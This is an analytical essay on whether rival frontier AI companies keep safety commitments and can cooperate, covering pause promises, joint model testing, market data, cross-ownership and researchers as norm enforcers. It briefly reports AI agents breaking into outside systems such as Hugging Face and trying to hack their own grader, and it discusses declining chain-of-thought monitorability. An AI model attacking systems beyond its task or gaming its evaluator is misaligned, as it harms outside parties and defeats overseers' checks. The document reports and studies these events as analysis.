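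In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to check whether the companies had kept them. They gave a company a point for an indicator only if they found public evidence from the company itself, dated no later than December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the points before discussing the rest.

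Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable levels of risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those levels (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

The frameworks were due in February 2025. By that December, only 12 of the 20 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories had done so. Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed.

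*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows both sets of scores.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
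| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% |
| Naver | Did not sign | 10% |

The other White House signatories scored between 13% (Apple) and 53% (IBM).

The White House scores are higher partly because a company could earn a point by documenting a modest step towards a vague promise. The Seoul scores measure how specific and complete a company's written plans are, against a standard that no AI company has come close to meeting. A company that copied the best part of every published framework would score only 54%. All six researchers did the study at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

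The White House results partly fit the idea that companies keep the promises that cost them least. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights, which is expensive, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it publicly, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than poor security.

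Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This does not show that membership made them more responsible. The members are among the largest developers and may have had more staff to document their work, and some received a point for sharing information because they belonged to the Forum.

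Frameworks are often worded so loosely that no one can tell whether a company has broken them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. They found one clear breach. xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of xAI's framework had also included specific danger thresholds, which the final framework left out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

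California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but the fine is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. The law may also encourage companies to promise less.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some leading developers have made some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific, stating that the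 company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Under its original policy, Anthropic made the stronger promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and argues that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

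Anthropic replaced the old promise with three conditional ones. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
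| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not require a company to delay in a close race if a competitor is careless or its safety is unknown. The pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest in such a race. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

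The second promise may rarely apply even if every competitor is careful. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of producing strong evidence that its model is safe. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and it would be lower with more competitors.

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's second promise takes effect only once it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. If two careful companies knew little about each other, both would keep their safeguards under OpenAI's rule, but neither would have promised to delay under Anthropic's. Anthropic's promise therefore depends more on good information about rivals.

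### A reciprocal strategy or a way out

A conditional promise can be a sensible way to cooperate. A company that copies its rival's last move gives the rival a reason to be careful, as the models of repeated games showed. But the same clause can also give a company an excuse to stop doing something expensive. The two readings predict different behaviour:

| | Reciprocal strategy | Way out |
|---|---|---|
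| When the company relaxes its safeguards | After a rival has relaxed its own | When they become expensive |
| If the rival becomes more careful | The company restores them | It leaves them as they are |
| Evidence about rivals | It works hard to get it | It makes little effort to get it |
| Rules that would bind everyone | It supports them | It resists or weakens them |

Anthropic's record fits neither reading perfectly. It dropped its promise to pause before any rival had forced it to, and it acknowledges in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The timing also raises suspicion, because two weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered further safety requirements. A company looking for a way out of its promise would do this, but a company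 could also honestly reconsider a promise when it first has to think seriously about keeping it.

Other evidence favours the reciprocal reading. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, was at first rather negative about the new policy but stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that only wanted an excuse to keep up would have had no reason to do either.

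The evidence on Anthropic's support for industry-wide rules is mixed. Its policy recommends that third parties judge the safety of all frontier developers. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), judged a leaked bill that the company had drafted "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

Changing a promise can damage trust even if the new promise is more realistic. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Rivals who drew the same conclusion would have less reason to keep their own promises.

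Conditional promises are also dangerous if every company measures its own risk against everyone else's. If five companies in turn each raise the existing level of risk by 10%, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far it can lower its own standards, but they can still keep falling if the rival's do.

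### What rivals share and test together

The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and dangerous new abilities. A warning about a new way to trick a chatbot reveals less commercially valuable information than a report of a dangerous new ability.

The public cannot see most of what companies share. In the study of the White House commitments, nine of the 16 companies had shown no evidence of sharing information about risks through a forum. Private cooperation may go further than outsiders realise. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a joint standards body before any of them publicly called for coordination in September 2026.

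OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. They published the results on the same day in August, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions but also made more mistakes.

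A rival is a useful tester because it has the necessary expertise and no commercial reason to hide the other company's faults. Anthropic's praise for o3 is especially credible because it made Anthropic's own models look worse. But companies that test each other can also go easy on each other to avoid a harsh report in return. Anthropic and OpenAI also each decided what to publish about the other.

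The exercise required little of either company. They tested models already on sale, so neither had to delay a release or reveal what it was building. It therefore did not address hidden internal progress, which can undermine pacing according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Testing models before release, perhaps through embedded evaluators, would reveal more and require more trust.

### Keeping dangerous findings secret

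On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), which *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called rare. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

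This kind of secrecy is a weakest-link problem. If both companies know about the same weakness, either can undo the other's restraint by publishing it. Any other laboratory that finds the weakness can do the same, and the companies pointed out that labs outside the United States are also doing this research.

They gave up some scientific credit by staying silent. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had detailed two other cryptographic attacks, but those did not affect any system in use. They seem to have stayed silent in December because the new findings were more dangerous.

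Even so, the statement is weak evidence that the companies would cooperate when it hurt them commercially. A company that published a way to break internet security would anger the public and gain no obvious market advantage, so staying silent was probably in each company's interest whatever the other did. The companies did not agree to slow their research, and argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government.

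Joining a public warning required even less sacrifice from companies. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter calling for "collective action" against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter urged organisations to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Signing could also help companies that sell AI models or security services gain customers.

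### Lawsuits, copying and hiring

The same companies have many reasons to distrust one another. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and OpenAI countersued. In 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers that summer, and Altman said it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In February 2026, Altman said that Anthropic's advertisements mocking ads in chatbots were dishonest.

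Hostility like this matters most if it makes a company's leaders care more about beating a particular rival, because greater enmity makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But public quarrels don't reliably measure enmity, since companies also sue and criticise each other for ordinary commercial reasons. Claims Journal reported that Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, and that Altman endorsed it too.

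Accusations of copying directly affect trust between developers. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company that fears copying has a reason to restrict access to its models and hide their reasoning, which also makes it harder for rivals to check that the models are safe.

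Companies can sometimes keep commercial disputes separate from safety work. Shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their joint tests in 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for allegedly breaking Anthropic's terms of use, which ban customers from using Claude to build competing products. But Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for safety testing.

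## What markets show about shared gains and the danger of being overtaken

If a company would lose little by being careful alone, it does not need to trust its rivals much. Nobody can directly observe the four payoffs in Askell and colleagues' table, but capability scores, market shares and share prospectuses show some of the factors those payoffs depend on.

### Exposure: how close the leaders are

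The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests of AI models into one score. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. OpenAI then took the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI's newsletter reported that it had scored a record 174. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the top models on the index.

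In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress, yet OpenAI closed it in about a week. OpenAI must have been building its model already, so the gap between released models can be larger than the gap between the companies. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an error range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so Anthropic's one-point lead in June may not have been real.

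At 14 points a year, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining amounts to about 1.6 points of progress. But the record rose 13 points between mid-June and early November, and at that pace six weeks amount to almost 4. A six-month delay would amount to 7 points even at the slower rate, more than the 5 points by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. A company that waited that long might also have to compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months.

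How much a company loses when a rival overtakes it depends on how quickly its customers leave. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 American businesses, tracks what share of these businesses pay each AI developer. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the figures for May and July, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives those for October.

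| 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | Almost 44% | Almost 40% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Many of these businesses pay both companies. The October shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of all those that pay for AI. These businesses can move work from one developer to the other without finding a new supplier, and Sizov thinks they are willing to switch back and forth as new models come out.

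Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers moved by much more than a percentage point between July and October, although OpenAI took the lead on Epoch's index before the end of that period. Technology companies are overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and many large corporations are missing. The number of customers is also a poor measure of spending, because 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI get from Ramp's customers.

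Anthropic's revenue gives a better idea of what a few bad months can cost. It grew by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, when the quality of its models was going through a rough patch compared with its rivals', according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz found this growth disappointing, although few companies in other industries would be disappointed by it.

Analysts disagree about how easily Anthropic could lose customers. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated its net revenue retention at 140%, which means that existing customers were spending 40% more with Anthropic than a year earlier. Retention can be that high even when customers shift much of their spending to a competitor. If a customer that spent $1 million, all of it with Anthropic, now spends $2.8 million and gives half to OpenAI, Anthropic's retention for that customer is 140%. An analyst interviewed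 in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that Anthropic still needed to make itself hard to replace.

Low exposure therefore partly holds. Fairly good evidence suggests that a company as large as Anthropic can afford a delay of a few weeks. Nobody has tried a delay of six months or a year, which could cost far more with rivals this close. Lost sales may not be the only reason to avoid slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors pressed ahead.

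### Advantage: what a lead is worth

Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). That is about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of the price depends on future growth. Much of the potential gain is still unclaimed. Hong found that when Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own office work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

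The leading companies are also competing for investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering that month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026).

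Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to make it race. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance profit against the interests of people it affects. But shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder for the company to raise money or reward staff with shares.

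Anthropic's bills for computing power put more direct pressure on the company. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, however much computing power it uses, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. Spread evenly, these minimum payments come to about $28 billion a year, or 41% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at that rate.

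A slowdown that held back sales would not reduce these bills. But a company that trains new models more slowly can use its computers to serve customers or do safety research. Anthropic was also profitable by some measures and had $131 billion in hand before the offering. The contracts therefore put pressure on Anthropic to keep selling, but they add pressure to train bigger models only if it cannot grow without them.

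A lead may be worth more if AI speeds up the research behind the next model. Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code each quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes using AI to speed up AI research the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

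Faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead. Suppose a company two months ahead builds a model that makes research 50% faster. In the two months before its rival has a similar model, the leader does three months' worth of work. The rival then speeds up too, and does the same work in two months. It is still two months behind, but the difference between the companies' models is now 50% larger. The leader benefits if customers will pay much more for that difference, or if it can use the extra revenue to buy computing power its rival cannot afford.

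Customers have so far had plenty of alternatives. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) fell by 21% in a month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a lower price than the previous versions had, even though Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index. The share of Ramp's business customers paying xAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects that a three-way race will push prices down further.

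Market data cannot test Gan's estimate that a one-year lead would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize to 55%, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has recently been close to a year ahead of the other. The small changes in Ramp's figures are consistent with a lead of a few weeks mattering little, but today's sales may be a poor guide to who wins a prize that depends on much more capable AI.

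The low advantage condition probably doesn't hold. Companies act on what they expect a lead to be worth, and judging by the share price, investors expect enormous profits from somewhere in this industry. It is much less certain how much of that value depends on being first. If several companies can share the market for years, as they do now, the temptation to cut corners on safety is smaller than the valuations suggest.

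### Shared upside: owning part of a rival

Amazon and Google sell their own AI models, but they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after its offering. They also keep a fee when Anthropic sells through their cloud marketplaces. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through such marketplaces. Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to The State of AI.

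A company that owns part of a rival gains less by taking the rival's customers. This can be bad for customers, but it might make a race safer. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 3 if both cooperate, 4 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. If Google also receives 13.4% of Anthropic's payoff, its own payoffs become:

| Google's payoff | Anthropic cooperates | Anthropic defects |
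|---|---|---|
| Google cooperates | 3.40 | 0.54 |
| Google defects | 4.00 | 1.13 |

Google now gains 0.6 from defecting instead of 1, whatever Anthropic does. The stake would have to reach a third to remove the temptation. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6% by converting all its loans to Anthropic into shares, but that would not be enough in this example. Anthropic's temptation does not change, because it gets no share of Google's or Amazon's profits.

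Google's conduct looks more like hedging. It makes money whether customers choose its own Gemini models or Claude. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google as continuing to accelerate its release of new models. Google might have moved even faster without its stake in Anthropic, but there is no sign that it is holding back to protect its investment. Its investment of roughly $33 billion has also made Anthropic a stronger competitor.

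Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can order it to slow down. Their other ties to Anthropic may reduce trust. Anthropic says in its prospectus that cloud providers could learn things about its operations that would help them compete with it, and that they might give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the deals create deep conflicts of interest.

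Shared upside exists only in part, and only for companies that own stakes in their competitors. Google and Amazon have a reason to want Anthropic to do well because they own stakes in it, but Anthropic can do well by racing. Their stakes would encourage caution only if they also believed that a slower industry would be worth more. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

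### Shared downside: whether one company's accident hurts all

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into computer systems outside their companies. In the best-known case, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei said that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

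Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons he had come to support slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His statement is evidence that an accident at one company can make a rival more careful, though it is only his own account and he had worried about such dangers for years.

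The political response also reached beyond OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated steps similar to placing embedded evaluators in every frontier company. The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. New rules for the whole industry would burden every developer because of one developer's accident, but the accord followed both the incidents and Anthropic's own lobbying, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

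Customers do not seem to have left OpenAI for its rivals or cut back on AI overall in response to the incidents. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI was slightly higher in October than in July, and spending on its models grew by 2.1% in October, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. The share paying for any AI rose by a percentage point. However, businesses might have bought even more AI without the incidents, and large corporations outside Ramp's data may be more cautious.

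Investors did not turn away either. Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record after the incidents became public. The market has therefore given developers little reason to fear one another's small accidents, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of a large one. American nuclear operators likewise had no experience, before 1979, of what an accident like Three Mile Island would do to their industry. Accidents as small as those of 2026 mostly do not harm other developers (moderate certainty), but a catastrophe probably would.

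### Whether safety wins customers and recruits

Amodei argues that companies can compete to be safer, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

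This could make caution profitable even for a company that cares nothing about safety. If a safety practice costs $20 million a year but helps a developer recruit ten researchers who are each worth $3 million a year more than the next best candidates, the developer gains $10 million a year. Its advantage fades as rivals copy the practice, but the copying makes the whole industry safer.

Amodei's account is plausible but hard to check. He does not name the practices or the companies that copied them, and a rival may have been planning to adopt a practice anyway. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that candidates may also praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. A dated record of which practices spread, and whether they spread first to companies that had lost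 candidates, would be much better evidence.

The evidence from customers is mixed. Fortune (2026) says that Anthropic became a favourite of business customers partly because of its focus on safety, but gives no figures and also credits its popular coding tool. In the third quarter, OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers, although Anthropic had not lost its reputation for safety. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) also reports this shift. Kharazian said that developers liked OpenAI's new model, while Fable 5 suffered from its high price and from rules that required Anthropic to keep customers' data.

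Customers may like a supplier with a reputation for safety and still dislike safeguards that get in their way. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports that developers had mixed reactions when Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale in July with new guardrails and limited access. The US government reacted more strongly to limits on its own use. After Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

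Amodei's support for new laws is also in some tension with the race to the top, since companies would need less compulsion if competition reliably rewarded safety. He acknowledges that a race to the bottom is "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. Karpf (2026) takes a harsher view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

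The most serious objection is that a careful leader also speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Gan's model allows a rough comparison of the two effects, because in it each month of safety research cuts the hazard rate at later stages by about 8%. If Anthropic's example led every developer to adopt practices that reduced the hazard by 20%, that would offset the loss of about two and a half months of safety research. The world would have been safer without Anthropic if its presence in the race had brought dangerous AI forward by more than those two and a half months.

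Nobody knows either figure, so it is uncertain whether the race to the top has made AI safer overall. Amodei adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to push so hard to be first, since a close second could still influence its rivals while doing less to hurry them.

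## Researchers across companies as enforcers of safety norms

Rival AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers, who read one another's papers and often stay in touch after changing employers. If these researchers agree on what careful development requires, they might hold their companies to it even when the companies do not trust each other.

### Experts who share beliefs across rival organisations

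Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want to bring about. Haas expected such groups to have most influence when leaders face an unfamiliar problem and are unsure what their own interests are.

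Emanuel Adler described another case the same year in *The Emergence of Cooperation*. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists argued that nuclear war was least likely if neither side could gain by striking first. They concluded that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to attack. Some of these experts joined or advised the Kennedy administration and put the argument to Soviet scientists at private conferences. The Soviet premier still rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, but the two countries signed a treaty limiting it in 1972. Adler gives the experts only part of the credit, because each government also had political reasons for adopting their ideas.

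AI safety researchers meet only some of Haas's requirements:

| Requirement | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|
| Recognised expertise | Yes. They include senior scientists at most of the leading companies |
| Shared values | Mostly. They want to prevent a catastrophe but weigh the benefits of AI differently |
| Shared beliefs about causes | Partly. Many think competition stops companies from slowing down alone, but their estimates of the danger vary widely |
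| Shared standards of evidence | Weak. They have no agreed test of whether a model will stay safe |
| A common policy | Partly. Many want the option of a slowdown, but they disagree about using it now |

The biggest gap may be the lack of an agreed test, whereas arms-control experts could at least count missiles. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind employee who wrote that researchers can test whether an AI model behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

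AI researchers also work for the competing companies they would be policing. This gives them access that Adler's experts never had, since American strategists could not take jobs in Moscow and later return home. But their employers can dismiss them, and many own shares whose value depends on their company outcompeting its rivals.

### What researchers can do to a company that cuts corners

Researchers have several ways to enforce a norm, and each changes different conditions for cooperation.

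| What researchers do | Conditions it mainly improves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Move between companies | High trust | They know how careful their former employer is |
| Publish together | High trust, low exposure | Companies learn what their rivals consider good practice, and shared methods make it cheaper to be careful alone |
| Refuse work | Low advantage | A company that cuts corners gains less speed |
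| Warn the public | Low advantage, shared downside | Customers and governments can punish the company or the whole industry |
| Inform outside evaluators | High trust, low advantage | Rivals get independent evidence, and a company that cheats is more likely to get caught |

Suppose a company secretly shortens its testing, 50 employees know about it, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outside evaluator. The chance that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company with a careful rival gets 4 from cutting corners and 3 from being careful. If getting caught would reduce its payoff by 2, it would get about 2.7 on average from cutting corners, which is less than the 3 it gets from being careful.

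This protection is fragile. If greater fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance of speaking to 0.5%, the chance of exposure falls to 22%. Cutting corners is then worth about 3.6, so the company again has reason to do it. The company could also let only ten people know, which would cut the chance of exposure to 18% even if each were as willing to speak as before.

Refusing to work gives researchers leverage only if they are hard to replace. If a tenth of a company's researchers refuse to work on a model, but their colleagues can take over 80% of their work, the company loses only 2% of its research. AI models that can do research would make the loss even smaller. Researchers may therefore be losing leverage as they become more worried.

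The strongest demonstration of staff power so far did not favour caution. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Altman returned within days, and three directors focused on advanced AI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). Employees may have thought the board had acted badly, but many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares.

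### Papers written with rivals

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of misconduct. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several independent groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which warned that some ways of training or designing models could make this reasoning unreadable or misleading. The paper recommended that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

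The joint paper led to something closer to a negotiation between companies. Two of its lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later joined OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Balesni worked there on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and that directors and senior executives knew about this work.

But the paper did not stop the problem from getting worse. Korbak and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that leading models were becoming harder to monitor, and Korbak had helped investigate this decline in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that readability was declining and that he wanted to prevent a race towards designs nobody could monitor. If such a design made models more capable, each company would be tempted to adopt it first, even if researchers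 had warned against it in a joint paper.

### Letters from employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and six of them withheld their names. They asked companies not to ban criticism about risks and to support open debate, as The Hill reported. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked for the freedom to enforce norms but did not accuse any company of breaking a specific one. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed how little they had disclosed.

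The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow the surveillance and weapons uses that Anthropic had refused. In a February 2026 letter, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. They were trying to address the trust problem in an assurance game, where each company needs to know where the others stand to decide whether to cooperate.

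Nearly 900 employees eventually signed the letter, according to Fortune (2026). The day after it appeared, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. OpenAI may not have given up its limits altogether, since it had considered enforcing them with technical safeguards, such as keeping its models in the cloud and out of weapons. Even so, the letter had shown Anthropic where its rivals' employees stood, but this was a poor guide to what OpenAI's management would do.

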